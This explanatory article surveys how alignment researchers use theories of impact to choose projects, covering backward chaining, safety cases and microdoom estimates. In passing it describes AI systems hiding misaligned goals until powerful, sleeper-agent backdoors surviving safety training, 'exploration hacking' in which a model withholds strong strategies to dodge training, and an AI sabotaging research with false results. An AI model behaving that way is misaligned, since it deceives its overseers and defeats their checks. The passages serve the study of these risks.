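# Theory-of-impact reasoning in choosing alignment research projects

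## What a theory of impact is and why alignment researchers ask for one

In AI alignment research, a theory of impact (also called a theory of change) is a stated chain of steps by which a piece of research would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Researchers use these theories to choose between projects, justify their choices to mentors and funders, and criticise one another's work. They disagree about how far a project should depend on having one. Some start from the catastrophe and reason back to something they could do this month, while others start from a puzzle, a technique that seems to be working or a skill they want to learn, and consider the work's usefulness later.

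Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an unfinished survey that he now labels out of date, Neel Nanda wrote that the field's basic question is what would make the development of AGI safer. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In this literature, catastrophic risk is the chance that such systems kill most or all people, or permanently take control of the future from them. Many writers call this "existential risk" or "x-risk".

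Nanda described several ways this could happen. An AI system might hide its aims until it had the power to act on them. People might hand over more and more decisions to systems that optimise something easy to measure, such as GDP, and find the arrangement too entrenched to correct. Or many parties might get AGI at about the same time and fail to cooperate. Researchers who worry about different dangers do very different work. Nanda's examples include writing papers on decision theory and training language models to summarise text.

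A theory of impact explains how work on better summaries could help prevent extinction, which isn't obvious. It might go roughly like this: no simple formula scores a summary, so researchers have to train the model on human judgements; methods for doing that well could later help people supervise AI on tasks they can barely check; and better supervision would make it less likely that a powerful system ends up with the wrong aims. Each of those steps could be false, and writing them down at least lets other people say which one they doubt.

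### Reasoning from either end

In backward chaining, or backchaining, a researcher starts from the goal, asks what would achieve it, and repeats the question until they reach something they can do now. In forward chaining, a researcher starts from what they can do or what looks promising now, and works out later what it is good for.

A puzzle in the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) shows both. You have to bring exactly six quarts of water from a river, using unmarked nine-quart and four-quart pails. Working forward, you fill and pour and see what amounts you get. If you fill the big pail and then fill the small one from it, five quarts remain in the big pail. If you empty the small pail and fill it from the big one again, one quart remains. You can go on like this for a while without knowing whether you are getting closer.

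To work backward, you imagine that the big pail already holds six quarts. It could have been full a moment earlier, before you poured out three quarts. You would pour out exactly three if you topped up a small pail that already held one. So the problem is now to get one quart. Anyone who has played with the pails for a few minutes has already happened to produce one quart by aimless pouring, but you learn that you need it by working backward.

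### Where the idea came from

Pólya traced working backward to the Greek geometers. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon used a related method in a computer program, the General Problem Solver. The program compared its present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet apply the operation, it made the missing condition a new subgoal and started again. The terms "forward chaining" and "backward chaining" became standard with later AI programs that reasoned from stored rules.

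The term "theory of change" comes from a different field, the evaluation of social programmes. Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) discusses neighbourhood anti-poverty initiatives in the United States, whose sponsors had begun to wonder whether the usual outcome measures could capture such complicated programmes. Weiss proposed that evaluators write out the assumptions about how and why a programme would work, in as much detail as possible, and then collect data on each one to see where the expected chain of events breaks down.

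Her example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. She split it into fifteen small steps: the young people hear about the course, sign up, attend regularly and learn the skills, employers have jobs to offer in that trade, the trainees keep the jobs they get, and so on. Any of these steps can fail. Suppose each succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others (an illustrative figure, not hers). Then all fifteen succeed only about one time in five. Weiss thought that having so many steps that could fail helped explain why even the best of these programmes raised employment by only perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

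She also questioned the organizers' assumption that young people are out of work because they lack skills and good habits. If the real cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, even a perfectly run course will change very little. Similarly, if alignment researchers build on a mistaken account of how AI would go wrong, all their experiments can succeed without reducing the risk.

Weiss studied existing programmes and traced the chain from activity to outcome. She was careful about her claims because evaluators had by then carried out only a few large studies of this kind. Over the following years, others used the tool for planning. Anderson (2004) presented it that way in *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning*, a report for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. Brest (2010), in *The Power of Theories of Change*, counted strategies based on sound theories of change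 among the basic tenets of strategic philanthropy. By 2016 the direction had reversed. In Bridgespan's *Theory of Change* (2016), a short guide for donors, the donor begins with the change they want to see and works backward through everything that would have to happen, including who would have to act and why they would be likely to.

The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz picked up the phrase "theory of change" from nonprofit organisations. His March 2010 blog post *Theory of Change* contrasted it with what he called a theory of action, in which you look at what you already know how to do and apply it to your cause. If you want a smaller defence budget, for example, you write a post about it if you have a blog, or publish a paper if you are an academic. Swartz instead worked backward from the goal. Passing a smaller budget takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's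 signature, so you have to know what influences politicians: their convictions, their chances of re-election and pressure from their peers. To change their convictions you need someone they trust, because they won't listen to you, so you find out whom they trust and how to persuade those people. Swartz admitted that it could take a long time to reach anything you could do yourself.

In another essay, *A Theory of Change*, Swartz complained that most campaigns have a few steps at the beginning (write to your newspaper) and a few at the end (the ice caps stop melting), with a miracle expected in between. Many research proposals have the same gap. But a reader named Seth Finkelstein raised a good objection in the comments on Swartz's 2010 post. You can reason all the way back from your goal and find that nobody knows how to do the step you arrive at, which is a real possibility in alignment.

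### How it reached alignment

The idea probably reached the alignment field partly through Swartz's essay, which people quoted and debated on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish informally. Grant-making is another likely route. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide, tells funding applicants to give their best guess as to whether and how their project helps alignment, which is a request for a theory of impact, though not by that name. The guide also suggests asking established researchers the same question, and writing out the full story of how a plan produces value, down to an ending such as "somehow, we don't all die".

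The same year, Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* collected 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, would reduce existential risk. He already worked in the area and made the list partly to clarify his own thinking. A later essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, rejects most of the arguments, largely on the ground that other methods would probably achieve the same goals better.

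Individual researchers routinely ask the question too. In *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023), Dane Sherburn, who had been through a training programme for alignment researchers, first asks whether he can tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk. He thinks it is even better to estimate how many "microdooms" the project averts, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

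The question can end a project immediately. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe three weeks in the same programme. They had planned to look for a better version of information theory, the mathematics of measuring information. Then Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, asked them for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment. They didn't have one, so they went back to choosing a project. Their next idea, which they kept, was to fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning (training by reward) and look at which weights changed, in the hope of learning what makes a system act like an agent. Their account can't show whether Yudkowsky's question saved them from wasted work or deprived the field of a useful result, since nobody carried out the abandoned project.

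People sometimes write a theory of impact without explaining how the work would reduce risk. An online review of the field gives each research area a line headed "Theory of Change". Under *Other interpretability*, which by the review's estimate occupies the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, that line only lists activities: explore alternative conceptual frameworks, try methods inspired by physics, "Or be 'pragmatic'". It has no explanation of how any of these would lower the risk, perhaps because the category is a catch-all that no single causal chain could cover.

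### Why the choice is hard

Pólya's puzzle is easy in ways that alignment is not. The solver knows every available move, can check at the end that the pail holds six quarts, and wastes only some water with a wrong pour.

Nanda attributed much of the alignment field's confusion to researchers having to reason about risks from a technology that does not exist yet. They must guess what the dangerous systems will be like and whether results about today's models will carry over to them. In a later interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, he said that real examples of the once hypothetical concerns were starting to appear, and noted that models can work out that someone is probably monitoring their reasoning. Researchers can now study some of the worrying behaviour directly, but they still have to bet that what they learn will hold for more capable systems.

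The success of alignment research is also hard to measure. Weiss could cite a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego where, after two years, about 6 percent more of the participants than of a control group had jobs, though part of the difference had faded by a five-year follow-up. Evaluators there could compare two groups and count how many people had jobs. Alignment researchers have no control group for the survival of humanity, and by the time they can see the outcome, it is too late to pick a better project.

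Nanda's account of training suggests why intermediate tests help less than one would like. Developers select a neural network for doing well on the training data, but a network with an unintended goal may also do well if that goal calls for the same behaviour there. If such a network understood its situation, it would have a reason to keep behaving as intended until it no longer needed to. A training method that removes a bad goal could therefore produce the same test scores as one that only teaches a model to hide it.

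This worry has some experimental support. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez describes his team's work on "sleeper agents" at Anthropic, an AI company. The researchers tested whether standard safety training removes bad behaviour from a model, and found that in some cases it does not. They could tell because they had planted the behaviour themselves, but a developer who doesn't know what to look for can't check this way.

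Theoretical work has even less contact with evidence that could prove it wrong. Garrett and colleagues first wanted a general method for finding exact definitions of intuitive concepts, such as agency, and planned to test it by having volunteers define simpler ones, such as roundness. They later judged that such weak evidence would have made it very hard to stay on track toward something useful.

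The ordinary rewards of research don't correct for any of this. Reviewers ask whether a result is new and correct, and a paper can be both without changing the risk. The 2022 career guide tells students not to worry about whether their early projects help with alignment, because admission to a doctoral programme in machine learning depends mainly on publications and reference letters. It also warns them about getting stuck in research that sounds helpful but has no path to impact, which it says can happen even to people on a safety team.

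The guide quotes a complaint from alignment researcher Rohin Shah that explains much of the demand for theories of impact. People, he says, enter an area, look at what others are doing, and spend a few minutes or perhaps hours thinking about why anyone would do it. He considers this a fine way to start, and did it himself. But he says they then continue for years without asking how their work leads to the outcome they want, and he expects this to make much of it "orders of magnitude less useful than it could be". This is one experienced person's impression, and nobody has measured the effect. Still, researchers who do this would not learn that something was wrong from the usual papers and conferences.

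A newcomer also can't simply follow the experts. According to the guide, most alignment researchers think that most alignment research other than their own is somewhere between useless and harmful. Even if that is a considerable exaggeration, the newcomer still has to choose which experts to follow.

### The positions

Researchers have drawn different rules from these difficulties. Some recommend working backward from the catastrophe to a project, and some of them also estimate the probability of each "world", meaning each way the future or the alignment problem could turn out, in which the result would matter. Others would follow curiosity, and a commenter under Garrett and colleagues' post looked forward, half in jest, to an age of research "motivated by curiosity and tractability". Perez starts from what can be done now. The career guide advises people in their first few years to go where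 they will learn the most, whether or not the work there is alignment work. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a mixture of approaches. His team aims at problems that matter for safety and checks its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that researchers can already study on today's models.

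## The case for working backward from catastrophic risk

People who favor working backward from catastrophe when choosing alignment projects usually begin with the lack of feedback. A company that sells something nobody wants runs out of money, but people can run a useless alignment project for years without noticing. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, calls this "hidden failure". Researchers can work on the wrong problem, such as the fairness of AI systems when the main danger is misalignment. They can also produce work that doesn't help solve the right problem, such as a technically new but unhelpful interpretability result, or carry out a good plan badly.

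The essay argues that trying to predict a project's impact is worthwhile even in so young a field, because people need to think harder about impact when no established method will guide them. It adds that imperfect predictions are still useful, because experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help. That seems right as far as it goes, since you can avoid several bad projects without recognising the best one. But the essay opens with Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of the field, who thinks his own work is barely more likely than not to do more good than harm. If he is right, reasoning that seems solid may still lead researchers to work that does more harm than good.

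### The streetlight argument

John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that when researchers choose the wrong problems, they mostly err toward ones that are easy to study. Hidden failure alone wouldn't explain this pattern, because it would produce errors in no particular direction. Wentworth compares the pattern to the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park and looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

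Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its human overseers could be fooled. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Funders can see Bob's outputs but not his effect on human survival, so over time the field fills with researchers like him, even though nobody has been lazy or dishonest. Wentworth thinks AI companies select in a similar way, because an executive who wants to race ahead and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt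 whichever expert's view of the risk is easiest to reconcile with racing.

He also thinks that individuals avoid hard problems. Carol, for example, notices that tampered sensors could make a problem undetectable. She thinks for a few seconds about how to manage without trusting the sensors, has no ideas, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this by telling herself that the simplified problem will at least give marginal progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part.

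The selection argument is stronger than the flinching argument because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. Wentworth notes that it works the same way whether or not the easy problems are the right ones, so it can't show that Bob is wasting his time. The flinching argument treats every defence Carol offers as evidence of flinching. If you argue her out of one rationalisation, she will supposedly find another, but some of her reasons might be good. A later reviewer of the essay thought much of what it calls streetlighting was correct attention to what is tractable, and said it was wrong about the technical background of some newcomers.

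Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is misdirected and points to other essays for the argument. In one of them, Nate Soares goes through current proposals and explains why he thinks they neglect the "hard bit", the moment when a system's capabilities take off and its alignment fails to keep up. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shares some of this concern, even though AISI has made Bob's topic, debate, an early focus of its alignment work. In its 2025 research agenda, the team complains that researchers struggle to tell which problems matter most and so concentrate on the theoretically appealing or empirically tractable ones. Agreement between people with such different tastes is some evidence for Wentworth's assumption, though none of them has measured how much research is misdirected.

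Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with about the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he says can see ways to make progress where others see none, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. Oddly, this remedy doesn't include a procedure for choosing projects. On his account, Carol could easily write a theory of impact, and it would be one more rationalisation. Working backward can therefore help her only if it can lead her to a conclusion she doesn't want.

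### From the outcome to this month's work

You start with the outcome you want, such as lower odds that humanity wipes itself out with superintelligent AI. Then you list the critical paths, the few ways to bring that outcome about. One advocate counts two: raising the chance that people build superintelligence safely, and lowering the chance that they build it unsafely. Ambitious theoretical work and some interpretability research are meant to help with the first. Governance and AI control are meant to help with the second, where AI control means trying to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. If a plan seems unlikely to help along either path, you drop it before spending time on the details.

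Next you ask what a path needs, and what that needs in turn, until you reach something you could do. Suppose you are considering researching cheaper ways to monitor AI systems. Monitoring doesn't change how anyone builds a system, so it has to serve the second path. It could do that by letting people use more capable systems than would otherwise be safe, while still stopping short of superintelligence. But this only happens if the leading companies adopt the technique, so you have to either work at an interested company or publicise the research well enough that companies notice. They are more likely to adopt something cheap, so a slightly more accurate monitor that costs twice as much could well be worth less. You wouldn't have learned this from the technical question alone.

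Finally, you check whether each link is realistic. For example, will companies invest in control at all, and do they pay attention to research from outside their own teams?

In an essay series on how to solve the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith gives a more detailed account than these two paths, with two acceptable end states. In "victory", humanity avoids losing control and gets the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", it keeps control but gives up some of those benefits. Either outcome requires developers to keep their most powerful systems within the range they can handle safely. They need safety progress to widen that range, risk evaluation to find its limits, and capability restraint to stay within them. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave coated in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorer needs a heat lamp to melt the slime (safety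 progress), a flashlight to see it (risk evaluation), and the self-control to stand still until it has gone (capability restraint).

His map also includes intermediate goals, such as a global pause on frontier AI development, or AI systems that can safely do alignment research. These make working backward more manageable, since it is easier to plan for a pause than for the survival of humanity. You still have to explain why reaching one makes the rest of the path easier. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a pause first and then human researchers with enhanced abilities, so the pause is meant to lead to the second step. He also warns against insisting on a plan that works however hard the problem is, because someone fixed on provable safety may neglect duller measures that would help. To follow that advice, you need some idea of how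 likely the harder versions of the problem are.

### A worked chain: testing for biological risk

The advocate who counts two critical paths wants the resulting story to be "unreasonably specific". Every added detail makes the story less likely to come true as told, but that is acceptable because it isn't meant as a forecast. If you can't imagine even one concrete sequence of events in which your work helps, that is a bad sign. A specific story also gives other people something to criticize.

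Suppose you are thinking of joining a team at a leading AI company that tests its models for biological risk, such as whether they could help someone make a weapon. The story might go like this:

1. Tests show how dangerous a system is without making it any safer, so the work can only help by stopping people from building or releasing unsafe systems.
2. For that to happen, someone has to make a decision, either about regulation or about whether to train or release a system that the tests have flagged.
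3. A company is more likely to listen to its own testers than to outsiders, so you should work inside one.
4. Biological risk is alarming enough that a bad result might lead the company to hold back a model or slow down altogether.
5. The particular test you are building tells the company something important about that risk.

Once you have written this down, you don't have to redo all of it for each new test. You can ask only about the end of the chain and revisit the earlier steps now and then.

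The fourth step, the company's response, matters most. Even if the danger is real and the test is excellent, the work achieves nothing along this path if the company releases the model anyway with no extra safeguards. Someone who thinks the company would act therefore has a much better reason to take the job than someone who thinks it would find an excuse. These two people could agree completely about biology and test design, but without the chain they might spend a long time arguing about both.

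The story also leaves out the work's counterfactual impact. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that this is roughly zero if a company had commercial reasons to do the safety work anyway, because someone else would have done it. This complicates the fourth step, because a company that cares more about its test results is more likely to act on them, but also more likely to have hired a competent tester without you. So the job matters most if the company would respond to a bad result but wouldn't have looked very hard for one, or if you can find something your replacement would miss.

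### Can't you tell a story like this about anything?

You more or less can, and the same advocate considers the following chain of reasoning entirely sound. Countries have to coordinate to avoid building superintelligence. That takes politicians, who listen at least partly to the public. People are more likely to come round to an idea the more they hear about it, and your friends and family are part of the public, so you should talk to them about extinction.

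Each link is reasonable, so the test is easy to pass. A researcher with a favourite project can usually construct an equally reasonable chain for it. A handful of the researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) disagreed with its goal because they thought people in AI safety typically spend too much time on theories of impact.

This is a good objection to treating a story as proof that a project will help. It is a weaker objection to using the story as a filter, because failing the test can count against a project even if passing it doesn't count in its favor. Some projects do fail, as the information-theory plan did when Yudkowsky asked for an example. But the filter only works if researchers are willing to conclude that their work doesn't help, and those who write the story after choosing the project usually aren't.

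The advocate also admits that a sound story shows only that a project helps, not whether another would help more. Talking to your family might be worthwhile but much less useful than talking to your political representative. To compare options, the advocate suggests picturing an archery target on which each ring has perhaps five to ten times less impact than the one inside it. If you want the United States and China to sign a treaty banning superintelligence, the bullseye is being Donald Trump or Xi Jinping. Their closest advisers are one ring out, and a policy writer whom those advisers read is two rings out. You can try to move inward or make many attempts from an outer ring. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, takes the second approach and plans to teach thousands of people a year.

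On those figures, someone three rings out has between 125 and 1,000 times less impact than someone at the centre, so thousands of shots could make up the difference. The numbers are guesses, though, and the target doesn't account for your chance of getting where you aim. Very few people who set out to advise a president end up doing it. The picture also suits lobbying better than research, because we know who has to sign a treaty but can't yet say which theorem or training method belongs at the centre.

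### Stories of success and stories of failure

All these chains start from a good outcome and work backward. Orthogonal, a theoretical alignment research organisation, takes this approach further than most. It looks for an "at least remotely plausible" story of how the world escapes AI doom, then tries to study only what fits that story. In its story, researchers write a goal entirely in mathematics that would lead to good outcomes if a powerful AI pursued it. They also design an AI that takes such a goal as input and acts on it. Orthogonal insists on mathematics because it thinks a goal that relies on human concepts inside an AI's model of the world will break when the AI learns more and rearranges those concepts.

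Having a complete plan gives Orthogonal a reason to ignore questions that occupy other people, such as what goals GPT-4 has, but it also makes everything depend on that plan. Orthogonal concedes that "we still mostly die", and that its approach may not save even 10 percent of worlds. It hopes only to account for most of the worlds that survive. It also believes that most current attempts to shape what goes on inside AI systems do net harm when published, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a plan with such low odds of success.

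You can also start from the catastrophe, trace the events that would lead to it, and look for one you can prevent. Suppose a bomb is about to explode. If you work backward from keeping everyone safe, you might decide to defuse it, realise that you don't know how, and conclude that you should take a bomb disposal class, which you don't have time for. If you instead ask why the bomb will hurt people, you get a sequence of events: a timer reaches zero, current flows, the explosive goes off, and bits of metal hit people standing nearby with nothing to shield them. You could stop the timer or break the circuit, but you could also move the people or put up a wall.

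Richard Ngo's argument for the danger of AI has four steps that you could treat in the same way. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, those systems will pursue large-scale, long-term goals, the goals will be misaligned with ours, and the systems will end up controlling the future. Economic incentives make the first step hard to prevent, so you would concentrate on the shakier ones in the middle. The systems might develop large-scale goals because training rewards goal-directed behaviour and because goals that start small grow in scope. You could therefore look for training environments that don't reward such behaviour, tasks that don't require it, which may include predicting data, or ways to keep goals small. The goals would be misaligned because human values are complicated and developers can't instil them without small errors. That suggests working on better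 ways to instil them, on systems that stay safe despite the errors, or on simple goals that are safe enough, such as imitating people.

A plan succeeds only if every step works, while you can prevent a disaster by blocking one step. People also find it easier to be specific about something they expect to happen. Both points make failure stories appealing, but blocking a step prevents only that particular disaster. You learn little about the others, just as finding no bug in the first ten lines of a thousand-line program leaves you knowing little about the rest. The story may also be wrong, in which case you could spend years guarding against something that was never going to happen.

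The choice depends on what you expect by default. Looking for links to break is a sensible way to pick projects if you think AI will probably go well unless something specific goes wrong. But if you think, as Orthogonal does, that AI kills everyone unless somebody builds the right thing, you have to work out what that is.

### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Because chains of reasoning go out of date, one researcher who planned to assist Orthogonal wrote down which events would change the plan. The researcher divided alignment into steering, which means getting an AI to pursue whatever goal you choose, and finding a goal worth giving it. If you solve steering first, your solution may leak, or someone else may rediscover it, before anyone has found a good goal. Finding a good goal first avoids creating a powerful tool before there is a safe use for it, though someone still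 has to solve steering. So the researcher chose to work on goals and to keep any interesting ideas about steering private for now.

The researcher then listed events that would change the plan. If anyone clearly solves one of the two problems, the researcher will switch to the other. If a global pause actually constrains Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, they will work more on steering, because it is the harder problem and there would be time for it. If somebody finds a way to boost the abilities of alignment researchers, they will stop other work, get the boost and reconsider the whole plan. If they get feedback that the work is doing serious harm, with no easy fix, they will give up technical alignment research.

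This offers some protection against the rationalising that Wentworth describes, because it is awkward to ignore a condition you set yourself. But most of these triggers are large external events that may never happen, and none is simply a lack of progress, so someone could spend ten years looking for a good goal without success and still be following the plan.

### Safety cases as a source of research problems

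UK AISI's alignment team works backward to find problems for other people to solve. It starts from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have written these for decades. No one can yet write a convincing one for AI systems much more capable than people, so the team sketches the argument a developer would want to make and looks for the parts that nobody can support. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau describes how the team starts with the main claim that a model is safe to use on some range of problems, breaks it into the claims that would have to be true, and keeps going until it reaches concrete research problems. *Safety Cases* (2024) had already listed motivating technical research among the benefits of writing such arguments.

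Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The company trains it through debate, in a game designed so that honest answers win. To show that the system is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

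1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays that well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a somewhat larger figure, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim holds only where individual decisions carry low stakes. This means ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most harm any single decision can do and k is how long the system runs before developers retrain it.

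The first claim leads to a problem that someone could start on now. Training might stall because of exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying strategies that would earn high rewards so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep it from people. The company would therefore need evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't know how to get robust evidence of this. They suggest some experiments. In one, researchers train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back.

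In other places, Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box in the diagram blank. They don't know, for instance, how to support the claim that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate won't change its outcome. These blanks are probably the best answer to the worry about plausible stories, because they show that the team looked for the weakest links in its own argument and published them, which someone trying to persuade you would avoid doing.

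The team also seems to have learned something from the exercise. UK AISI says the open problems it lists were not new, though the sketch made it clearer what needed solving. But in the comments under the agenda, a team member said the work had suggested that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the problem than they had thought. A commenter who didn't expect debate to pan out still thought the work led to broadly useful subproblems. That matters because subproblems useful only for debate would lose their value if debate failed.

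The institute has since funded this approach. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the institute's Alignment Project awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, and the fund is to provide about £27 million. UK AISI also welcomes proposals that address its questions through problems it hasn't listed, so it isn't relying entirely on its own chain of reasoning.

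Specialists in safety-critical engineering are more critical of how alignment researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, rather than because it didn't crash in testing, and that they develop the safety case alongside the aircraft. A case built only at the end risks becoming what the profession calls "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. A theory of impact written for a grant application, long after the researcher has settled on the project, has much the same defect. The debate sketch mostly escapes this criticism because it predates the system and leaves its gaps visible.

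Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting safety cases into separate components, and this objection is harder to answer. The stages of a system's development affect one another, so evidence about each part may not add up to evidence about the whole. UK AISI says that most of its open problems are modular, meaning that people can understand them without knowing the full debate argument and work on them without waiting for progress elsewhere. It can therefore hand a problem to a complexity theorist who has never worked on alignment. If the problem is not modular, the theorist could solve it without making the system any safer.

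## Estimating which worlds a result matters in

Every theory of impact holds in only some futures. Testing AI models for biological risk, for example, does little good in a future where companies ignore the results. So before committing to a project, some researchers ask in which worlds a successful result would change the outcome. If alignment turns out to be easy, a good new method may only duplicate what companies would have worked out for themselves. If it turns out to be extremely hard, people may still lose control of AI even if the method does everything its inventors hoped.

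You might expect this question to settle some arguments about priorities, but people who ask it have come to opposite conclusions.

### Easy worlds, hard worlds and the middle

Wentworth used this reasoning to argue for focusing on hard worlds in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most of engineering, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives in any world where this loop works for AI. The worlds where AI kills everyone are generally ones where the loop breaks, so people who want to reduce the risk should mostly focus on those worlds.

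Wentworth describes several ways iterative design could fail. One is that trying to reduce visible problems can hide them instead of fixing them. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write software that fails silently, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its output, has the same fault. It rewards whatever looks good to the raters, including mistakes they systematically miss.

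Other problems show up too late. Lead made petrol engines run more smoothly, and only decades of large-scale use could have revealed its harm. Sometimes nobody thinks to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who gets a design for a cheap fusion generator from an AI system and shares it online without asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb.

*Different senses of alignment by default*, an essay mainly about policy, puts the emphasis on the middle. It sorts views of the problem into five, from most to least hopeful:

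1. Advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it.
2. Market incentives are enough to keep dangerous systems from release.
3. Market incentives are enough when combined with ordinary concern about safety and ordinary regulation.
4. Alignment takes special effort, and the effort is likely to succeed.
5. Alignment is so hard that catastrophe is likely unless people radically curtail AI development.

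The essay calls the fourth kind of world the most "affectable". In the first three, extra effort is mostly unnecessary. In the fifth, people would have to restrict AI development worldwide, which is very hard to arrange. The writer gives the fourth kind slightly less than even odds but plans around it anyway, because effort there is less likely to be wasted.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) has a simpler version. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic thought that safety research was most likely to have an outsized impact in the intermediate scenarios. Anthropic builds advanced AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion,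 though that doesn't make it wrong. It also planned for the pessimistic scenarios, when it would gather evidence that safety techniques can't work and warn others. So research can be useful in a pessimistic scenario even if it can't solve the problem.

### From a believable story to microdooms

A believable story shows at most that the project helps in some world, and you can't tell from it how much weight to give each of these worlds. Sherburn begins his checklist, *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, with such a story but prefers a numerical estimate when he can make one.

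The tenth item on the list is also about impact. He asks whether the project could increase the risk, for example by making AI systems more capable. The other nine are practical. Can he explain the research question in a few sentences? Would any likely result change his mind, or does he already know what he will find? Could his mentor, or another he could recruit, give useful guidance? Will he get feedback within a week, or even a day? Can he run experiments 10 to 100 times faster by using pretrained models instead of fine-tuning his own? Can he get the data, computing power and money, and how soon? Does the project excite him, and will it fit into the time he is willing to give it? How easily could he leave if it went badly or something better came along?

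These are sensible questions, and most of them are indirectly relevant to impact, since a project that stalls prevents no harm. But none of the eleven is about whether someone else would do the work anyway. The list also lacks an example of a believable story, which one reader requested.

Microdooms give such stories a common unit. They measure the absolute change in risk, so a fall from 20 percent to 19.9999 percent is one microdoom. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction saves roughly 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

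*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses three deliberately simple models to estimate how much one additional career reduces the risk of catastrophe, measured in microdooms, or one-in-a-million chances of doom. The first assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, with everyone contributing equally, which gives about 10 microdooms per person. The second assumes diminishing returns, with the total benefit growing with the logarithm of the field's size and a field of 100,000 people reducing the risk by 20 points. The next person to join a field of 350 then averts about 49 microdooms. The third assumes that a tenth of the people do nine tenths of the good. Someone between the 10th and 90th percentiles averts between 10 and 270 microdooms, while the mean is 286, so more than nine people in ten avert less than the mean.

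These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The first two models assume that a larger field would cut the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points, then divide that benefit among the people in it. If safety research can't reduce the risk that much, their estimates are invalid. The results also depend on whether you measure the average person's contribution or the next person's. In the diminishing-returns model, the 350 people already in the field have averted about 290 microdooms each on average, roughly six times what the next person would avert. If the field had 1,100 people, the next person would avert only about 16.

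A reader of Sherburn's list doubted that one person's project could reach even one microdoom, and suggested counting in nanodooms, each a thousandth of a microdoom. The career estimates support this doubt. If a 20-year career averts 49 microdooms and the benefit is spread evenly, a three-month project averts about 0.6 microdooms.

People also disagree about what a microdoom is worth. At $5,000 per life, roughly what the best global health charities need to save one, a microdoom would be worth $40 million. The same reader recalled an estimate that people should spend up to about $100 million to cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, or only $1 million per microdoom. The unit might be more useful for comparing projects than for putting a dollar value on them.

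### The estimate as a formula

To estimate the value of a particular project, you can divide the future into worlds and ask what the project would do in each:

microdooms averted = 1,000,000 × s × a × c × Σ [P(w) × R(w) × r(w)]

P(w) is the probability of world w, and R(w) is the risk of catastrophe there without the project. The relative reduction, r(w), is the fraction of that risk the project would remove if it succeeded and people used the result. The Σ means that you multiply these three for each world and add up the products. You then multiply the sum by s, the chance that the research succeeds; a, the chance that developers adopt the result if it does; and c, the share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway. You can divide up the worlds by how hard alignment is, when advanced AI arrives, or anything else that affects the result.

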